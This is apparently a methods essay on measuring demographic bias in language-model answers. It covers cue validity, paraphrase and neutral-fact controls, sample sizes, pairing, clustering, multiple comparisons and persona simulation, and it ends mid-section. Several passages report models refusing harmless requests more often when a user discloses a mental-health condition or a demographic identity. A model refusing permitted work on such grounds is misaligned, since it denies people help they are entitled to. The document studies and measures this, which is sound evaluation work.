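Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They expanded 501 requests for advice on health, salaries and the law into 14,440 by varying details such as the city. Adding labels, names, dialect and earlier conversations brought the total to 14.8 million prompts. They sent these to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models could answer only "yes", "no" or a salary.

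The analysis works with shifts. For every request, the researchers subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one:

shift = answer with cue − answer without cue

Each cue for each group then has a list of shifts, one per request. The correlation between two cues' lists is near 1 if the cues change the same answers in the same way, and near 0 if the changes are unrelated.

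For race, lists for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when both used the same kind of cue, while lists for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 when the kind of cue differed. A Black-sounding name therefore changed the pattern of answers almost exactly as a white-sounding name did, and rather differently from the label "Black". The results for gender were similar.

The correlations between particular cues for the same racial group show where the disagreement lies:

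| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| AAVE and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

In the terms of Campbell and Fiske, the 0.99 is evidence of reliability, and only the lower figures bear on validity.

A constant difference between two groups doesn't affect a correlation, so the 0.98 doesn't show that Black and white users got the same answers. If a model recommended $5,000 less to every Black user, the correlation between the two lists would still be 1. The researchers therefore also divided the average outcome for one group by the average for the other, where a ratio of 1 means the averages are equal.

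The study tested three models on three kinds of advice, giving nine model-task pairs. At least two cues gave clear gaps in opposite directions in eight of the nine pairs for race and eight of the nine for gender. The researchers also identified the most common conclusion across all the cues for each pair. A single cue led to a different conclusion in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

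A conclusion could be a gap in either direction or no gap, so some of the disagreements in those percentages are between "a small gap" and "no gap". The majority conclusion is also not necessarily correct. The three lists of names count as three of the seven or eight cues and nearly always agree with one another, so they strongly influence the majority conclusion. This helps to explain why names never disagreed with it for gender.

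Many of the reversals are also tiny. All the gender ratios lie between 0.976 and 1.046. In GPT-5.2's health advice, women's rate of "yes" answers ranged from 1.5% below men's with one cue to 0.1% above it with another. This counts as a reversal because the number of prompts was large. The cue affected the answers much more than gender did. In a smaller rerun of GPT-5.2 under eight conditions, seven with cues and one without, the share of "yes" answers to the health questions ranged from 72% to 92%, and the average recommended salary ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600.

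The study is strong evidence against drawing conclusions from the direction of a small gap found with one cue. It is weaker evidence that demographic tests can't measure anything, which is how some readers may interpret "lacks construct validity" in the paper's first title. Another version has a narrower title that describes the evidence better, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. The gender comparison covers only Black and white men and women.

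### Whether the model notices the category

Two cues might disagree because the model recognises the group from one and misses it in the other. Tonneau and colleagues checked this for race by showing each model the same prompts and asking it to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. They told it that most of the prompts contained demographic cues and that it should make its best guess. These are the shares of prompts with a cue for a Black user that each model classified as Black:

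| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAVE | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Only the label reliably conveyed race to any of the models. A test that uses an earlier conversation as the cue and finds no difference between Black and white users may only show that the model couldn't distinguish them.

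The paper has no such table for gender. The nearest evidence comes from Neplenbroek and colleagues, who had Kimi K2.6 guess users' gender from real conversations. It scored 58.6 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for always choosing the most common answer. The model could infer gender to some extent, but a woman's conversation is a much weaker cue to her gender than the statement "I'm a woman".

A cue can also change the answers without any sign that the model has identified the group. OLMo 2 never classified an AAVE prompt as coming from a Black user, yet AAVE changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. The wording alone may have caused the change.

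To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a regression for each model and type of advice:

answer = average for this request + a × (model infers Black) + b × (cue is for a Black user) + c × (reading grade) + error

Here *a* estimates how much the answer differs when the model infers that the user is Black rather than white, *b* does the same for the group the researchers meant to signal, and *c* is the change for each additional reading grade. The reading grade is the Flesch-Kincaid score, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of American schooling a text requires. It averaged 6.1 without a cue; AAVE lowered it by 0.7, names and labels raised it by 1.1 to 1.6, and earlier conversations raised it by about 5.

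Reading grade was a significant predictor in all nine regressions, and inferred race was significant in seven. For Llama's health advice, an inferred race of Black was associated with 5 more "yes" answers per 100 prompts, while intended race made a difference of only 0.4. Each additional reading grade was associated with about 1.25 fewer "yes" answers per 100 prompts, so an earlier conversation that raises the grade by 5 would be associated with about 6 fewer, a larger difference than the one for inferred race.

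This doesn't prove that harder text causes different advice. The reading grade depends heavily on the kind of cue, and the regression has no separate term for that, so *c* may also include the effects of a long prompt or a change of topic. The regression for Llama's health advice explains under 5% of the variation in its answers. When the researchers repeated the analysis with controls for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, most of the significant effects of inferred race remained, but the effect in Llama's legal advice fell from 4.1 points to 0.4. The result still gives evaluators a reason to check whether their cue changes the length or difficulty of the prompt before they attribute a difference to the group.

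### More personas and more tasks

Weeber and colleagues widened the comparison to ten personas defined by gender, race or age, including a non-binary one. They tested seven models with six cues. Four of the cues gave a label or a name in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used an earlier conversation, written either with a real person or entirely by language models. A system prompt is text that an app's developer places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it.

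The eight tasks covered advice on health, law, benefits, politics and salaries, as well as checking medical claims, judging who was at fault in Reddit posts, and writing about political issues. With three demographic variables, this gave 24 comparisons for each cue. Labels in the user's message produced significant differences between personas in 20 of the 24 comparisons, while names in the system prompt did so in only one.

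An evaluator could thus have reported widespread bias or almost none, depending on the cue. However, the cues differed in both kind and position, so the contrast between 20 and 1 doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Real conversations, the most realistic of the six cues, produced significant differences in nine of the 24 comparisons. At least one other cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. The real conversations are still an imperfect standard, because each persona had just five of them and the researchers did not match their topics, so one unusual chat could have affected the result for a whole group.

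In six of the eight tasks, models responded differently to non-binary personas than to male personas, female personas, or both, mainly with labels but also with some of the conversations. Depending on the cue, models were over five percentage points less accurate for non-binary than for male personas when judging Reddit posts or medical claims. They were also more likely to advise non-binary users to see a doctor. A study with only male and female personas would have missed these differences.

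### Why the two studies report such different correlations

Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, while Tonneau and colleagues report 0.66. These figures aren't directly comparable because Weeber and colleagues correlate the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlate shifts from the baseline.

An example with invented refusal rates shows how much this matters:

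| Request | No cue | With a label | With a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a shed lock | 10% | 12% | 9% |
| Copying a door key | 50% | 49% | 52% |
| Disabling a car alarm | 90% | 91% | 89% |

Refusal rates with a label and with a name correlate at more than 0.99, because the model refuses the car alarm request far more often than the shed request whatever the cue. The shifts from the baseline are +2, −1 and +1 points for the label, and −1, +2 and −1 for the name. These shifts correlate at about −0.95, because the name lowers refusals whenever the label raises them.

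Correlating the answers shows whether a model still behaves in broadly the same way with another cue. Correlating the shifts from the baseline is more informative about what the cue does, because it removes differences between requests that have nothing to do with demographics. However, both lists of shifts subtract the same baseline, so an unusually high or low baseline answer pushes both in the same direction and can make two cues look more alike than they are. Running the baseline several times reduces this problem.

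Most evaluators want to know whether the gap between two groups stays the same when the cue changes. Neither correlation measures this, so they should compare the gaps directly.

### System prompt or user's message

Developers can put a user's details in the system prompt, and users can state them in their own messages. Weeber and colleagues found that information in the user's message had the stronger effect, and they suggest this is because it comes later. They note that this contradicts *Position is Power*, in which Neumann and colleagues report more bias from system prompts.

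Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models about a user's identity in either the system prompt or the user prompt, and asked for descriptions of 50 demographic groups. For each group, they measured how much the negativity of the description varied with the user's identity. It varied more when the identity was in the system prompt in five of the six models, most of all in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a second experiment, models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. The explicit system prompt again usually moved the rankings further from the baseline.

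However, the two versions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message said "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt said "You are talking to" a person with that identity, and then told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". This instruction to adapt to the identity could explain much of the difference in results. When the system prompt described the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the transplant question in an imitation of Black dialect, beginning "A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants". With the identity in the user's message, it answered in standard English.

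Weeber and colleagues don't perfectly isolate the effect of position either, since their example cues also change in wording, from "The user is" to "I am". They also measured other outcomes, mostly on other models. GPT-4o mini, the only model in both studies, showed almost no difference between explicit system prompts and user messages in the description experiment, unlike the other models tested there.

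The disagreement is therefore not good evidence that either position has more influence in general. A cleaner test would put the same sentence, such as "The user is a woman", in each position and run both versions with and without an instruction to adapt the answer, which would separate the effect of position from the effect of the instruction. An evaluator testing a particular app can simply put the information wherever the app puts it.

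### A cue audit

Tonneau and colleagues recommend auditing a cue before using it to draw conclusions about a group. In a practical audit, researchers check whether the model infers the category, what else the cue changed, and whether two realistic cues give consistent results.

To check whether the model infers the category from the cue, the evaluator shows it each version of the prompt in a separate conversation and asks for the user's gender, orientation or highest qualification, with "unknown" as an option. The version with no cue needs the same check, because some models assume a category by default. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, for example, classified almost every user as white when the prompt had no cue. If the model identifies the category no more often with the cue than without it, finding no difference in the main test is very weak evidence about how the model treats the group. Even a model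 that identifies the category when asked may not use it in an ordinary reply. It also helps to have a few people read the cues, as Vedula and colleagues did, because the model and the evaluator may share a stereotype.

To find out what else changed, the evaluator should read the two prompts side by side and note differences in length, reading grade, tone and topic, and any other facts about the user that the cue suggests. The best way to limit these differences is to write the cues in matched pairs. "I'm a man, and my husband has lost the key to our shed" and "I'm a man, and my wife has lost the key to our shed" differ by one word. The partner's gender has to change, but the user's gender, his marriage and the lost key stay the same. For education, one user could ask earlier in the conversation about preparing for the GED, an American alternative to a high school diploma, and the other about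 preparing for an exam that university graduates take. The exams would differ, but both conversations would be about studying.

The evaluator can also add a neutral cue of the same form, such as "I'm a man, and my neighbour has lost the key to our shed". If this cue changes the answers as much as the other two do, the added sentence has more effect than the orientation it implies.

For the last part of the audit, the evaluator needs at least two cues that real users might plausibly produce, and they should be of different kinds. Continuing the invented test, suppose that an audit of cues for a gay man gave these results, each compared with a matched cue for a straight man:

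| Cue | Model infers that he is gay or bisexual | Gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm a gay man." | 100% | 10 points |
| A mention of his husband | 95% | 1 point |
| An earlier chat about a holiday with his boyfriend | 90% | 2 points |

The model recognises the category almost every time, but only the label raises refusals by much. The evaluator can report that the sentence "I'm a gay man" raises refusals by 10 points and that the other two cues have much smaller effects. Averaging the three gaps and reporting that being gay raises refusals by 4.3 points would be misleading, since none of the cues has an effect of about that size.

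If the model had inferred the man's orientation from the mention of his husband only 5% of the time, the evaluator could not tell whether the gap for that cue was small because the model treats gay and straight men alike or because it missed the word "husband". The evaluator would need a clearer cue to compare with the label.

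## Telling a demographic effect from ordinary variation

A model's answers can change when the evaluator edits the prompt, even if the meaning stays the same. Suppose a model refuses more requests after "The user is a woman" than after "The user is a man". Before calling this an effect of gender, the evaluator needs to know how much the refusal rate changes between two wordings with the same meaning, such as "The user is a man" and "The person asking is a man".

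In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, using five wordings of the question. For 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement, the answer changed between wordings. Part of this variation was random. On a smaller set of statements, three identical prompts gave inconsistent answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. They ran all the prompts at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next word.

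The order of the answer options can also affect results. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a paper on gender bias, reports that its control models changed between 22% and 63% of their top answers when only that order changed.

### Comparing a gender swap with a paraphrase

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every demographic edit also changes the text of the prompt. If "male" is replaced with "female", the model may be reacting to the patient's gender or to the change in text. They therefore compare each demographic edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much text but keeps the meaning, as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

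Their opening example uses 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is not evidence of serious bias by itself. In a larger version, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

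To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured what share of the tokens (the word fragments a model processes) each demographic edit changed, and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed a similar share. In one 58-token message about arm pain, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". The match matters because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. The researchers also tried a simpler baseline, adding the same irrelevant sentence about a family member to the start of every prompt.

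They used five measures of how much the answers changed. The flip rate is the share of answers that switch, for example from yes to no. Mutual information and the phi coefficient measure how well the answers before and after the edit agree across the whole dataset. The other two, Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, then:

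KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) × log [P(k) / Q(k)], summed over the possible answers k

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0, when the answer probabilities are identical, to 1. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same, so the flip rate doesn't register the change, but JSD is about 0.02. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the JSD for the paraphrase from the JSD for the demographic edit, then tested whether the average difference was above zero.

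In their main experiment, they reanalyzed MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that changes to gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. It has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the language more uncertain, or made it more colourful. With three questions, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models, this gave 120 tests, of which only 5 remained significant against the paraphrase baseline. All five concerned colourful language in the smaller model, so none of the 60 tests about gender remained significant.

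Rerunning the unchanged prompt would not have been a sufficient control. Fourteen of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model differed significantly from the model's own random variation, including two gender swaps in the larger model. Twelve of those 14, including both gender swaps, were not significant when compared with the paraphrase baseline. The two analyses used different statistics, though, so the baseline may not explain the whole drop.

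The method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers.

### Changes that cancel out and changes that add up

In another reanalysis, Yang and colleagues used 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a test of high-stakes decisions, to compare a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles. The larger Llama model was more likely to answer "yes" for several of them. Describing the person as non-binary raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.70 on average, enough to raise a 50% probability to 67%. Yet none of the 14 contrasts was significant against the paraphrase baseline.

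This doesn't rule out a consistent lean, because the five measures ignore the direction of a change. In this invented example, a gender swap and a harmless rewording each change 30 answers out of 200:

| Edit | Help becomes refusal | Refusal becomes help | Net change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" to "woman" | 25 | 5 | +20 (10 points) |
| "The user is a man" to "The person asking is a man" | 15 | 15 | 0 |

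Both edits have a flip rate of 15%, but only the gender swap makes refusals more common. An evaluator who wants to know whether women get more refusals should compare the net changes.

Yang and colleagues tested the direction of the effect in a different dataset of 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, asking Qwen3-32B for each person's profession. A regression showed that making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly significant shift, even though swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Few answers changed because the model usually gave its answer a very high probability. They did not run this regression on DiscrimEval, so the result there means only that the demographic edits changed the answers no more than paraphrases did.

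The medical results come from one hundred patients, too few to reveal small effects. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning also sets the threshold for a demographic effect too high. JSD and KL require the model's probabilities, which companies do not provide for some closed models, such as Claude. With those models, an evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers or rely on refusal rates.

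### Adding a drink preference

Paraphrasing a prompt adds no fact about the user, so the evaluator also needs a control prompt that states a neutral fact, such as "The user prefers tea to coffee".

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, used such a control in a study of mental-health disclosure. Models received harmless versions of 176 multi-step tasks with no biography, with a bland one about an office job and hobbies, or with the same biography plus "I have a mental health condition." These were some of the refusal rates:

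| Model | No biography | Bland biography | Bland biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

Opus's refusals rise by 18.2 points, of which the job and hobbies account for 10.3 and the disclosure for 7.9. Without the middle column, the whole increase would seem to come from the disclosure. Some of the 7.9 points might come from adding another sentence, whatever it says. A fourth version, ending with "I prefer tea to coffee." instead of the disclosure, would check for that.

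Irrelevant details can also affect accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks, assigning the models personas defined by a name or a favourite colour, and found drops in accuracy of almost 30 percentage points. These figures are for the worst-performing irrelevant persona, so a typical drop would be smaller. For a demographic test, a colour is a better control than a name, since names suggest gender and ethnicity.

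Few details are completely neutral. "Prefers beer" might suggest a man, and "prefers sweet tea" an American from the South, so it is safer to use several details, in pairs such as tea and coffee or cats and dogs. If refusal rates differ by 1 to 4 points within these pairs, a 3-point gap between men and women is within the ordinary range, but a 10-point gap deserves attention.

### How many requests a gap needs

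In the invented test, the model refused 10% of 200 requests from the "male" user and 20% from the "LGBTQ" user. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 200] ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from roughly 3 to 17 points. The observed gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true gap could be small or large.

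Smaller gaps need far more data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions that an evaluation needs. For two refusal rates p₁ and p₂ from separate sets of requests, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. To distinguish 10% from 13%, the evaluator needs about 1,770 independent answers per level, or 3,540 in all.

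An interaction is harder to detect than a single gap because it is a difference between two gaps, each with its own error. Detecting a 3-point interaction takes about twice as many answers per cell (one combination of levels, such as "gay man") as detecting a 3-point gap. It also involves four cells instead of two, so the total is four times as large, about 14,200 answers. Detecting a 1.5-point interaction would quadruple that total.

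In the earlier example that crossed gender with orientation, the interaction was 8 points. With 200 independent answers in each of the four cells, its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so there may be no interaction. The evidence for the average orientation effect of 6 points is stronger, because its interval, from about 1 to 11 points, excludes zero.

An evaluator can legitimately cross variables without testing every interaction. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) combines gender, race and age in 12 personas but estimates only the average effect of each, so its results can't show whether, for example, the effect of gender depends on race.

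### Pairing answers by request

The formulas above treat the two groups' requests as unrelated. In practice, the model usually gets the same 200 requests for each user, and some requests are much more likely to be refused than others. Comparing the two answers to each request removes much of this variation.

Suppose that the model refuses 16 requests from both users, 4 only from the "male" user and 24 only from the "LGBTQ" user. The totals are still 20 and 40 refusals, and the gap is still 10 points. Only the 28 requests with different outcomes affect the paired standard error:

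√[28 − (24 − 4)² / 200] / 200 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The interval narrows from 3–17 points to about 5–15 without any extra prompts. How much it narrows depends on how closely refusals for the two users agree, so the evaluator has to keep the result for each request as well as the totals.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing can help when comparing two models on 164 coding problems. The smallest detectable difference was about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing by problem, and between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging several answers to each problem. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two user descriptions on one model, though the gains may differ.

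### Why repeated answers are not new requests

Averaging several answers to one request reduces the effect of randomness in the model's output, but it does not increase the number of requests tested. Suppose an evaluator has 20 requests and collects 100 answers to each. If the model always refuses two of the requests and always answers the other 18, the 2,000 answers contain no more information than one answer to each request. Treating all 2,000 as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the 10% refusal rate, when the correct figure is 6.7.

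Miller separates the two sources of error. With n requests and K answers to each:

variance of the average = (variance between requests + random variance within a request / K) / n

Collecting more answers per request reduces only the random variation among answers to the same request. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer to two cuts the total variance by a third and going to four cuts it by half, but even an unlimited number could cut it by only two thirds. Reducing it further requires new requests. If the claim is only about a fixed list of requests, such as the prompts sent by 20 buttons in an app, more answers per request are enough because no other requests matter.

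Paraphrases of one request are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, when estimating error. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses 54 variants of each prompt, with 25 answers to each variant, and treats all 1,350 answers to a prompt as dependent. The usual method is a clustered standard error, which allows for similarity among answers to the same request. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does both paired and clustered calculations.

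Varying the wording is still worthwhile, because a test with only one wording may measure a quirk of that wording. Gan and colleagues estimated each model's bias from 200 answers. Their estimates were off by 10.6 points on average when all the answers came from one prompt template, but by only 1.9 points when the answers were spread randomly over 360 templates. Those templates also varied the task and the role given to the model, so harmless rewordings alone would probably matter less. In the invented test, the evaluator could use "The user is" for some requests and "The person asking is" for others, keeping the same form for every group within a request.

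If a language model decides which replies count as refusals, scoring adds another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored factors such as the choice of judge and the phrasing of its prompt. An interval that accounted for these factors would be two to three times as wide. Some of the judge's errors cancel out in a comparison between groups, but only if it makes the same errors for each group. Rescoring a sample with a second judge is an easy way to check this.

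### What 27 cells cost

Testing every combination of three genders, three sexual orientations and three levels of education takes 27 cells, before adding a second cue. At 200 requests each, that is 5,400 prompts, which is affordable. The number of comparisons is a bigger problem, because 27 cells make 351 possible pairs (27 × 26 / 2). If the model treated everyone identically, about 18 of those pairs would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. An evaluator who looked through all 351 and wrote up the most striking ones would therefore almost always find differences to report, even if there were no demographic effect.

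Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, in which they asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice while posing as eight users who differed in age, gender and nationality. They compared all 28 pairs of users on four measures of tone. This makes 224 comparisons across the two models, so about 11 would fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if demographics had no effect. The smallest p-value in their tables, which show the largest gaps on two of the measures, is 0.012, for GPT-4 using more hedging words such as "might" with a younger US-born man than with an older US-born woman. Correcting for just the 28 pairs on one measure would lower the threshold to 0.0018, and this result would not meet it. The researchers say they did not correct their p-values and call the findings exploratory, but the abstract states the hedging result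 without that warning.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 351 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.014%, and detecting a difference between 10% and 13% would take almost 4,900 independent answers per cell instead of 1,770. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits a broad search for problems that will then be checked with new prompts.

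It is better to make only a few comparisons and to choose them before seeing the results. These are called planned contrasts. One could compare gay and straight users averaged over gender and education, and a second could test whether that gap depends on gender. Averaging over many cells also makes a comparison more precise than one between two cells. In the career-advice study, GPT-4's hedging score, averaged over gender and nationality, is 0.48 for older users and 0.68 for younger ones. That comparison uses all 240 of the model's answers, whereas a comparison of two cells uses only 60. Anyone who noticed the age difference in the published table would still need new data to test it, because choosing a contrast after seeing the results brings back the original problem.

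### Partial pooling across small cells

Sometimes the evaluator does need an estimate for every cell. Taking each cell's result at face value exaggerates the extremes, because the cells with the largest gaps are often those with the most luck. Giving every cell the overall average would hide real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each cell's estimate towards the average, and moves the noisier ones further:

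pooled estimate = w × the cell's own gap + (1 − w) × the average gap

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the cell's gap, and *τ* measures how much the true gaps vary from cell to cell. Software for multilevel models estimates *τ* from all the cells together.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that refusals are 4 points above the baseline in the average cell and that the true gaps vary by about 3 points (*τ* = 3). The cell for bisexual women without a high school diploma has an observed gap of 14 points. With only 50 requests, its standard error is about 7 points, so *w* is 0.16 and the pooled estimate is 5.6 points. With 1,000 requests, the cell's own result would get more weight (*w* = 0.79), and the estimate would be 11.9 points.

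Partial pooling can understate a problem that affects only one small group. If a language model treats non-binary users very differently from everyone else, an average made up mostly of men and women predicts their results poorly. A better statistical model first estimates the separate effects of gender, orientation and education, then moves each cell towards what those effects predict. The evaluator should also report the unpooled figures and write more requests for any small cell with a surprising result.

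### When a small cell shows no difference

With 50 requests per level instead of 200, refusal rates of 10% and 20% would give a 95% interval for the difference of about −4 to 24 points. The gap would be the same size but no longer statistically significant. A test of this size would miss a real 10-point gap about seven times in ten. A finding of "no significant difference for non-binary users" may therefore reflect the small number of prompts more than the model's behavior.

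A model may refuse some users' requests even if a study records no refusals. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues recorded none in 30 requests for each of their eight users, and concluded that access was uniform. But a model that refused 9.5% of requests from one of these users would still answer all 30 about one time in twenty. Career advice is unlikely to prompt refusals anyway, and the 240 answers from each model make a high overall refusal rate very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about any single group.

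To claim equal treatment, the evaluator has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, and then show that the true gap is probably smaller. This is an equivalence test, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise fixes its limits in advance. If the limit is 3 points either way, the whole 90% interval must usually fall between −3 and 3. If the model's true refusal rate is 10% for both groups, the evaluator needs about 1,700 independent answers per group, or somewhat fewer with pairing, for an 80% chance of passing. An evaluator with 50 requests should report the interval and say that the result is inconclusive.

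## Comparing demographic personas with real people

Researchers also use demographic labels to make a model speak for a group, usually because recruiting people costs more. They might tell it to answer a survey as a woman without a college degree, or to judge as a Black man whether a comment is offensive. Evaluators can check these model personas directly, unlike the user personas in the earlier tests, because real people from the group can answer the same questions.

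### How the check works

The evaluator asks the group and the model the same questions and records what share of the group chose each answer. The model answers once with the label and once without it. The evaluator then measures how far each set of the model's answers is from the group's, and the label works if the answers given with it are closer.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, print an example small enough to work through by hand. Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment that swears about laws on women's bodies. Llama 3.1 70B then rated it too, and its rows show the probability it gave to each rating:

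| | 1 (not offensive at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model, no label | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Model as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Model as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The men and the women both average 2.5, so a comparison of averages would miss that the men cluster together and the women disagree. A distance between whole distributions picks this up. Occhipinti and colleagues use the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), which treats the percentages as piles of earth and measures how much has to move, and how many steps, to turn one row into another:

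EMD = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 4

similarity = 1 − EMD / 4

P(k) is the model's total probability for ratings up to k, and Q(k) is the share of the group that gave those ratings. When the model is prompted as a woman, its running totals are 84%, 97%, 99% and 100%, while the real women's are 50%, 50%, 75% and 75%. The gaps add up to 1.30, which gives a similarity of about 0.67. Without the "woman" label, the similarity is 0.64, so the label seems to help slightly. The "man" label helps much more, raising similarity to the real men from 0.76 to 0.91.

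The small gain for "woman" is misleading. The label moved the model's average rating from about 1 point above the women's to 1.3 points below it. With the label, the model's ratings were also no closer to the women's than to the men's, with a similarity of about 0.67 to each. Scoring each persona against other groups as well as its own is therefore a useful check on discriminant validity.

With four raters, one person's answer changes a share by 25 percentage points, so the check needs many items. It also needs reference points for judging the result. Random answers give the lower one, and the similarity between two random halves of the same human group shows roughly how well a good imitation could score.

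### Whose judgments a model matches without a label

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares nine models' predictions with ratings by Americans in the POPQUORN dataset. The models predicted how "a person" would rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments and the politeness of 3,718 emails, both on five-point scales. On politeness, all nine models' predictions were closer to White raters' averages than to Black or Asian raters'. GPT-4's error, for example, was 0.11 points larger for Black raters than for White raters. On offensiveness, the error was significantly larger for Black raters than for White raters in six models and significantly smaller in one.

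Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on 7,210 texts, with ratings from 971 people. Two of their three tasks use POPQUORN, so the replication is only partly independent. The third task was rating how intimate a tweet is. Without a demographic label in the prompt, most models again matched White raters best. They matched men and women about equally well, with average gaps below 0.01. Averaged over the tasks, every model was closer to people with a college degree than to people with a graduate degree or people with a high school education or less.

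Part of the racial gap may come from the human data. Fewer Black and Asian people rated each text. An average of one or two ratings is noisier than an average of five, so predictions will tend to be further from it. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests). The default towards White raters therefore seems real, though smaller than in the raw figures.

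### Whether the label helps

When Sun and colleagues replaced "a person" with a specific identity, the results were inconsistent. The label "Asian" lowered GPT-4's error on politeness by 0.11 points, and "Black" raised it by 0.13. "Black" also seemed to improve GPT-3.5's predictions of offensiveness, but with that label the model gave no valid rating for 71.1% of the comments, compared with 1.3% when the prompt named no identity. The improvement was therefore measured only on the minority of comments with valid ratings. Evaluators should report invalid answers for each label before comparing errors.

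Averages can also hide a label's effect on particular groups. For the 12 instruction-tuned models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, adding a profile had almost no effect on average, because it helped with some groups and hurt with others. On offensiveness, the "Black" label lowered similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and the "Asian" and "woman" labels lowered similarity to Asian raters and women by 0.035 each. The largest drop was 0.087, for Black women.

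The paper concludes that labels help majority groups and hurt minority groups. That conclusion fits its results for race and gender better than those for education, where "high school" produced a small gain and "graduate degree" a small loss.

To find out why, the researchers compared how far each group's average rating differs from everyone's with how far the label moved the model's rating. These are some of the results for instruction-tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

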